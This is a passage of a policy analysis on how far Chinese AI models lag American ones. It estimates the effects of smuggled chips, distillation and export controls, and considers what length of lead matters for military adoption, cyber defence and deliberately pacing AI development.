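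National totals are a crude measure of what any one company can use. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, or more than 20 times their average. At an efficiency factor of 6, a ratio of 20 implies a lag of about 11 months. But a Chinese developer with few customers can put a larger share of its chips into training.

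### How many months leaked chips and answers could account for

The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a change in compute, because some of its errors cancel out. Without smuggled chips and the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, China would have had 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million, as calculated earlier. That would increase the compute ratio by a factor of 1.65. With the leader's compute growing 4.6 times a year, the lag would be about two months longer at an efficiency factor of 3 or 6, and one month longer at 60.

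Leaked chips shortened the lag in compute by five to nine months, but they probably shortened the lag in models by only a month or two. Models also improve through better methods, so each month of lag in models corresponds to a bigger difference in compute.

Distillation may matter more. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that the lag could almost double without distillation. The article puts the present lag at three to six months, which would mean that distillation saves Chinese developers up to six months. The saving may have grown, because American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and distillation lets a follower skip some of this work.

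Adding the two effects to the present lag gives about 7 to 14 months without leakage. The top of that range is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 13–14 months, which also removes some legitimate ways of following. These figures are rough. Khan's estimate is one analyst's judgment, and the effects may not add up, since a developer that lost its smuggled chips would have more reason to distil. Still, the best available guess is that leakage has cut the lag by about half, a reduction of months. The claim that the lag fell from 8–10 years to 2–4 would require leakage to have cut it by at least four years.

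### How short the lag might be without controls

CSIS thinks it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead in AI if the United States had not restricted chips. Before the controls, leading Chinese companies spent nearly as much as American ones on data centres and published nearly as many highly cited papers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* describes a scenario in which the controls are lifted and tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips flow into China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so that would take years.

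If China had half as much compute as the United States, the formula with growth would give a lag of two to three months at an efficiency factor of 3 or 6. At a factor of 6, the present compute ratios of 5 to 16 give a lag of six to ten months. So the controls might be adding roughly three to eight months, if they are the only reason China has less than half of America's compute. They probably aren't the only reason, since American companies have also raised their spending enormously.

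History also gives some reason to doubt that China would be ahead. Huawei's PanGu-α already trailed GPT-3 in 2021, when most Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. Mistral, which has never faced the controls, has been slower than DeepSeek.

### The tightening of late 2026 as a test

In the second half of 2026, the United States made both distillation and chip rental harder within a few months. This is the closest thing to an experiment on leakage. American companies moved to close a loophole, found in August, that exposed their models' reasoning. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99% but warns that this may not last. The rule on rented chips followed on 19 November. If leakage explains much of the short lag, the next Chinese models should arrive later or be weaker.

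The first reports fit this prediction. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but didn't. Moonshot has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to 12 months or more and that K4 might not appear until around mid-2027, as The Business Times reports.

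A longer interval between releases would greatly increase Moonshot's own lag. If each of its models is five months behind at release, its lag averages eight months with a six-month interval and 11 months with a 12-month interval. China's overall lag would grow by less, because another developer could overtake Moonshot between releases.

#### Problems with the evidence

The 12-month figure is a forecast for the worst case, in which Moonshot loses all of its overseas computing power. The rule doesn't go that far, since BIS can grant licences. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. All the sources are anonymous, and each of the main claims about causes comes from one person. Even insiders who know a company's plans well may be guessing about why a project is late.

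GLM-5.5 was also due in November, so it was at most a few weeks late when Reuters published its story on 26 November. One source said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year. The model has four times as many weights as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that same week. Training a model that much larger takes far more compute and can go wrong for purely technical reasons. Z.ai's engineers had also just been busy with another release.

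The chip rule probably had little to do with the November delay, since its grace period for existing data centres runs until 17 February 2027. But the rule may have begun to affect new capacity. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use.

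#### How to tell the two measures apart

The two measures should affect different models. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that safeguards against distillation would first slow the smaller updates between flagships. These updates depend on post-training, the later stage that refines particular skills. Limits on rented chips would mainly delay the flagships, which need huge pretraining runs. If Chan is right, delays to minor updates in early 2027 would point to the distillation safeguards, and delays to flagships later that year to the chip limits.

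According to VOA, the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Moonshot and Alibaba have also distilled other developers' models on a large scale, so a delay at either company could come from losing access to those models as well as to overseas data centres.

ByteDance and DeepSeek make a better comparison. ByteDance uses a large cluster in Malaysia, but AI Under Heaven reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He argued that copying Claude could close the gap but would rarely let a company take the lead. DeepSeek is in roughly the opposite position, since Anthropic accuses it of heavy distillation and it is moving to Huawei's chips. If only ByteDance falls further behind in 2027, rented chips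 were probably the more important channel. If only DeepSeek does, distillation probably mattered more, although trouble with Huawei's chips could also be the cause.

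## How long a lead export controls need to assume

Whether export controls give a government enough time to do something useful depends on two delays. The onset delay is the time between a control taking legal effect and affecting the follower's models. The use time is how long the leader needs to turn a new capability into the benefit it wants, such as a patched network or a weapon in service. Once the onset delay has passed, the follower's lag behind the leader, including any lag the control adds, must exceed the use time.

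Suppose American developers build a model in January 2029 that can break into most networks, and defenders need 12 months with it to repair the worst flaws. If China is seven months behind, it has a similar model in August 2029, five months before the repairs are finished. A control that adds six months to the lag gives defenders enough time, but only if it starts to slow Chinese models before August. A control that adds three months cuts the exposed period from five months to two. If defenders need only four months, neither control helps, because the lag is already long enough.

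### How long each control takes to work

A ban on chip sales blocks a developer's next order but leaves it with the chips it already has. The developer would have needed perhaps six to 12 months to buy and install the new chips, and another six to 18 to develop a model on them. The ban therefore takes roughly one to two years to affect the developer's models. It affects services sooner, because a company can run its existing models on new chips as soon as it has installed them.

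Limits on rented chips can work faster, because a customer loses the chips on the day the contract ends. The November 2026 rule gives existing data centres until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that chips already in transit could still ship under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. If a developer loses its rented chips in February, the effect on models it was about to start training would show six to 18 months later, between August 2027 and August 2028, when those models would have come out. An interruption to a training run already in progress would show sooner.

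Equipment controls take several years to have an effect, because a factory that can't buy new machines keeps using its old ones. The 2019 ban on extreme-ultraviolet machines was clearly holding SMIC back by about 2023. Huawei escaped much of the effect until its Ascend 950 chip, because TSMC had made many of the dies for its earlier chips. A new equipment control would probably take three or four years to affect Chinese chip production and another year or two to affect models.

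The table applies these delays to a capability that the leader gains in January 2029 or January 2034. With a seven-month lag, China would match it in August of the same year, so a control has to start working before then. The delay for safeguards against distillation is a guess based on the weeks or months it takes to train a model on another model's answers.

| Measure | Onset delay | Latest start for a capability of January 2029 | Latest start for a capability of January 2034 |
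|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against distillation | 1–6 months | February to July 2029 | February to July 2034 |
| Limits on rented chips | 9–21 months | November 2027 to November 2028 | November 2032 to November 2033 |
| Limits on chip sales | 12–24 months | August 2027 to August 2028 | August 2032 to August 2033 |
| Limits on equipment | About 5 years | August 2024 | August 2029 |

These are the last dates at which a control could affect the lead in that capability at all. A government that wants the full effect has to start earlier, because the follower's old chips lose value only gradually.

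The right choice of control therefore depends on when a government expects the decisive capabilities. If it expects them in 2029, new limits on chipmaking equipment come too late, though the limits from 2019 and 2022 still help. Limits on servicing might be an exception, since the machines already in Chinese factories need maintenance and parts. If it expects them in 2034, equipment limits may matter most, because without them China might by then be making enough chips to need few American ones.

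The lead needed also depends on what happens after a decisive capability arrives. The US-China Business Council's *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition* describes a common belief in a "critical window", after which AI progress takes off and the leader can't be caught. In Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI can keep improving itself until it far surpasses humans, but if progress reaches limits, spending on adoption makes more sense than spending everything on the frontier. Someone who expects a takeoff can therefore value a six-month lead that someone else considers too short to use.

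### Whether a lead of months helps armed forces that need years

The US military is slow to adopt new technology even when it has the money. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight obstacles, including resistance to change, slow purchasing, a weakened industrial base and the need for testing. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. The Army first paired helicopters with drones in Iraq in 2006, and he describes the two decades since as stagnation.

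Steckler thinks a total war would reduce most of these obstacles, but not all. The military would still need factories for drones, substitutes for Chinese parts, and new training and tactics. Scharre illustrates the effect of urgency with armoured vehicles. The military fielded 10,000 of them in about 18 months after Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, made them a priority in 2007. Even that took more than twice as long as the present lag in AI models.

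Yet Anthropic expects a government whose models have a new military capability to field it "in weeks, not years". The history of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, partly reconciles this with Steckler's examples. Maven has been in development since 2017, but giving an existing system a better model can be much quicker than building one. According to an official whom Steckler cites, image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. A lead of a few months is therefore worth something to armed forces that have already built such a system, but very little to others.

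A better model helps only if the rest of the organisation can keep up. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Not every target that analysts process leads to a strike, but the capacity to process 5,000 targets a day far exceeded the number of strikes required.

The follower's armed forces need time too. The test at the start of this section assumes that the follower can act as soon as it has the model, which is reasonable for a hacker but not for an army. For weapons, a better formula is

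lead in the field = lag in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If both countries take five years to put a new AI model into military use, a seven-month lead in models is still a seven-month lead in the field. So The Cipher Brief goes too far in calling such a lead effectively meaningless just because adoption takes years. But if the United States takes 24 months and China takes 12, China fields the capability five months earlier despite its weaker models. There are no good public figures for how long the Chinese military takes.

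In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre makes the most developed case that adoption matters more than invention, arguing that the United States can no longer count on a technological advantage. He points out that Britain developed aircraft carriers first but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it gave naval aviation to its air force. Scharre also cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Most of those armies fought without a large technological lead, so how they used their weapons mattered a great deal.

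In an earlier essay, Scharre (2026) blamed the delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture rather than ethical policies. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) also describes the American problem as institutional, not technological. The government has added to the delays by making it harder for the military to use some of the country's best models. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

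#### Why compute can matter even when the models are equal

Scharre still supports chip controls, because a military needs computing power to use a model on a large scale. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares a published model to a free recipe, for which "every organization still needs its own kitchen". American companies control about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs.

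More compute lets the same model make more attempts. Suppose both sides have a model that finds a particular software flaw in one of every 100 attempts. A follower making 50 attempts has a 39% chance of finding the flaw, while a leader making 350 has a 97% chance. This advantage lasts as long as the difference in compute does, even after the follower matches the leader's model.

The argument is weaker for a military that needs only a small share of its country's chips. One per cent of China's estimated stock is about 28,000 H100-equivalents. By the rule of thumb for running a model, each could generate up to 500 tokens a second with the 400-billion-weight model from the first section's example, so together they could run up to about 280,000 automated agents at 50 tokens a second each. Real systems are much less efficient, but even a tenth as many agents would be more than most military tasks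 need today. China's chip supply would start to limit its military only if the military used AI on a far larger scale or had to compete with the civilian economy for chips.

### Giving the military a model before the public

Another way to lengthen the lead is to start using a model earlier. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposes this in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026). The Pentagon would place staff inside AI companies to learn what new models will be able to do. If they saw a major advance coming, the National Security Council could designate the model as important for "strategic overmatch". The military would then have exclusive use of it for some months before the public release, and the government would pay the company an "overmatch premium".

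An executive order had already set up a voluntary framework that gives federal agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. A longer period of early access would matter most against distillation, which can't start until the model is on sale. If the military gets a model four months before release, and the follower needs five months after release to match it, the military has the model for nine months before the follower catches up.

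The window would be shorter if China made the same advance on its own or stole the model. A long delay would also be expensive. Elbaum puts the interval between major releases at four to six months, so a four-month delay would keep a model off the market for most of the time before its successor was ready. A company that waited could lose customers and staff to rivals, and the compensation would have to cover those losses.

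Elbaum acknowledges that early access helps little unless the military adapts the models quickly. He wants it to train them on recent data from the places where it operates, and to run automatic tests to check that updates don't break anything that worked before. This would shorten the time it takes to put a model to use, as well as lengthen the window.

### Cyber defence and the case for 18 months

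A lead of months is most useful in cybersecurity, where a new model can be used without a factory or a training programme. Scharre also expects this field to adopt AI fastest, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary in her interview with him.

Chris McGuire gives the clearest estimate of the time available in *China's own Mythos is coming* (Financial Times, 2026). He wrote in April, after Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. He estimated that the United States had seven months to secure its digital infrastructure, because Chinese models were about seven months behind. He argued that tighter controls could extend this to 18 months or more, and that each extra month would mean "another bank, another hospital, another power grid secured".

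Seven months from April is November 2026, when BIS restricted rented chips. Even if the government had adopted all of McGuire's chip controls on the day he published, they would have taken one to two years to take effect, too long to extend the lead in Mythos's own abilities, so they could help only with later models. Restricting access to Mythos itself worked immediately, because nobody in China could distil a model they couldn't use.

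McGuire doesn't say how long the repairs would take, but some have been quick. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Even after a fix is published, an attacker can study it and use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update, as Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 showed. Hospitals and power companies often take longer than browser makers to install updates, so their use time is longer too.

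If defenders repair 8% of the remaining weak systems each month, they will have repaired 44% after seven months and 78% after 18. The rate is invented, but it illustrates why McGuire can value every extra month without naming a point at which the country is safe. At that rate, each month secures fewer systems than the one before. McGuire acknowledges that the work starts again with each stronger model.

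An 18-month lead seems to be near the limit of what the controls could achieve. Taking away every American-designed chip would leave China with about 0.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. That loss would add four or five months of lag, according to the formula in the previous section, with the leader's compute growing 4.6 times a year. Ending distillation might add as many as six more, by Saif Khan's estimate. Added to the seven-month lag, these make 17 or 18 months. But the United States can't take back chips that are already in China, and no safeguard stops all distillation, so the actual figure would be lower for some years.

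### Slowing development for the sake of safety

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a lead for a different reason. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible".

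If Chinese developers kept advancing at the old American pace, American developers with a seven-month lead could stop completely for seven months before China drew level. They could instead work at half speed for 14 months or at three-quarters speed for 28, since each option gives up seven months of progress. They would have longer if Chinese progress depended heavily on American models, because that progress would then slow too. This is why Gan's main follower, which lags by six months, needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

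Qian objects that nobody says when the lead is large enough to start slowing down. If it always needs to be larger, that need becomes a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. She also says the strategy contradicts itself, because one way to widen the lead is to develop American AI faster, including by having AI improve itself, which is the kind of progress advocates of pacing want to slow.

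Qian thinks that fear of China's other strengths keeps raising the lead that Americans demand, but that none of these strengths would let China overtake the United States during a short slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it still lacks the chips to turn that power into AI. Although some well-known researchers have returned to China, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Only 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese developers train largely on the same non-Chinese text as American developers.

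Qian's objection is strong because some safety measures would fit within the lead the United States already has. If every new model waited 30 days for tests, the lag between public releases would shrink by only one month in total, because developers could work on the next model in the meantime. But a one-year halt in development would need a lead of more than seven months unless China also slowed down. Advocates of pacing could answer Qian by specifying which tests or research need the time and how long they would take.

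### Whether policy could produce a lead of 12–24 months

Anthropic thinks the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it acted in 2026. It illustrates this with two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects "transformative AI systems" to have arrived. In the first, China doesn't match the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, smuggling, rented chips, looser controls and distillation keep China only a few months behind, and it gains an advantage by adopting AI faster.

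To reach the first scenario, Anthropic asks the government to close the gaps in the controls on chips and equipment, help companies stop distillation, and promote American AI abroad. It cites a study finding that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the same formula, that ratio gives a lag of only nine to 11 months. A 12-month lag would require a ratio of 14 to 28, and a 24-month lag would require a ratio of at least 190.

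The upper half of Anthropic's range must therefore depend on something other than how much compute the two countries have. Anthropic argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and discover better methods, and that its models will increasingly help with this research. If those methods stopped reaching China, its lag would keep growing. Slower growth in American compute would also lengthen the lag at a given ratio. With no growth, a ratio of 11 would give a lag of 16 to 26 months. A lead of 12–24 months is therefore possible, but it would be imprudent to plan on the controls producing it.

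### The argument that denial makes China self-reliant

Critics argue that export controls help China in the long run. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that three years of restrictions did not create a lasting gap and pushed China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient set of technologies. Sun (2026) makes the related argument in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls make China more dependent on scarce resources and so give it more incentive to acquire the capability for itself.

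China has a strong incentive to make its own chips, but it had one before the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years earlier. Selling China more chips, as critics of the controls propose, would probably not persuade it to remain dependent on them. The best evidence comes from two of those critics, Graylin and Rosenwasser, who note that when Washington allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers.

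A government that hopes to stay ahead of China for decades can't ignore the objection, because a captive market helps Huawei pay for better chips in the 2030s. But the controls deny China compute now, so a government that expects the decisive capabilities by 2029 can accept Huawei's later gains.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Chinese models' growing share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. That share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. The rise shows that cheap open models are popular with OpenRouter's customers, but it is weak evidence of how far those models trail the frontier.

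Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls gain time and that equipment controls still cause real delays, but argues that they can't decide who leads in AI. It looks mainly at whose technology other countries build on. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. A country could have the best model for seven months at a time and still lose the competition to supply the models others build on. That is a good reason not to expect lasting leadership from export controls, though the time they gain could still help defenders patch a network.

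#### What the controls cost allies and foreign customers

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail because of smuggling and better algorithms. It proposes also limiting who can train powerful models, who can use them and who can rent compute, since a rival would find it harder to get around all three. Allies would need to apply the same rules, but Washington has made that difficult by changing its own. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have had to plan around a global chip rule that lasted four months, looser controls on the H200 chip and attempts in Congress to tighten the controls again.

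Allies also pay some of the costs directly. According to McGuire, China bought more deep-ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML in 2024 than all other countries combined. The total ban he wants would therefore deprive the Dutch company of its largest market for those machines in order to protect an American lead.

Controls on models can damage trust even faster. On 12 June 2026, BIS went beyond its published rules and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai promptly advertised GLM-5.2 as a model anyone anywhere could download and run. They add that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad.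 The order would have kept those who are still foreign nationals from using their own companies' best models. The government reversed its decision on Fable 5, but foreign customers had learned they could lose access overnight.

#### The sales lost for each month of lead

The H200 licences allow a rough comparison between lost sales and time gained. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies, according to a House committee report described by Arora in *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. It isn't clear how many reached China, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s there.

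If each chip is equivalent to one H100, selling China 879,000 of them would increase its compute by almost a third and shorten its lag by about a month. Selling the full 3.4 million would shorten the lag by three or four months. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the smaller sale would bring in $22 billion and the larger one $85 billion. Refusing the sales could lose much less revenue than that, because Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere as long as demand exceeded supply.

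### Planning for a lead of eight years, three years or six months

The assumed lead determines which controls a government needs and how quickly it has to change them. The table outlines a policy consistent with each assumption.

| | Eight years | Three years | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader has time for | Most new weapons programmes | Hardening networks and adding AI to existing weapons | Tests before release, urgent repairs and model updates |
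| Main controls | Equipment and manufacturing know-how | Chips, rented compute and equipment | The same controls, in place beforehand, plus limits on access to models |
| Revision | Every two or three years | At least once a year | Every few months |
| Staged release | Unnecessary | Only for the most dangerous models | For every major advance in a dangerous skill |
| Evidence for a change | A new generation of Chinese machines or factories | A large change in China's compute | A Chinese model passes a private test of the skill in question |

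A government that assumed an eight-year lead and let China buy old chips would be wrong to expect to stay far ahead in models, because a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, does about an eighth as many operations a second as the H100. By that measure, 10,000 V100s could have completed the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about three months.

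Assuming a three-year lead would allow time for ordinary rule-making, but not if it is slow. The October 2023 rules restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, didn't say whether this covered renting out the chips. BIS didn't settle the question until November 2026, 37 months later, so this one loophole outlasted the assumed lead. BIS now maintains that such rentals had been illegal since 2023, but WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules. The law firm also reports that the government was split over whether to issue the new rule.

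If the lead is six months, no agency that works at this pace could respond to each new Chinese model. Chip controls would have to be in force long before the government knew which capability it wanted to protect, and their thresholds would need regular updates. If methods improve sixfold a year, the 750 H100s that a Chinese company can now rent without a licence will be able to do in late 2027 what 4,500 could do a year earlier. Officials would need the power to adjust such limits within weeks, and they would have to secure agreements on early access to models before developers built them.

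The evidence supports assuming a lead of about eight years for extreme-ultraviolet lithography and about three for AI chips. For AI models, the government should plan on six months, even while it tries to extend the lead to 12 or 18. If it plans on three years but has only six months, a two-year programme to secure hospitals would leave the last of them exposed for 18 months. Underestimating the lead would cause unnecessary hurry and some lost sales, which is usually less harmful.

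Equipment controls need a thorough review only every few years, unless China starts making usable chips with its own extreme-ultraviolet machines. Officials should review chip limits at least once a year, against updated estimates of both countries' compute. They should reconsider access to models whenever CAISI or another independent tester finds that a Chinese model has a skill that American defenders are still using their lead to prepare for. Evidence could also justify loosening a control, for example if Chinese developers released their flagship models on schedule in 2028 despite losing their rented chips. A model's high ranking in the week of its launch would not be a good reason to tighten or loosen controls.
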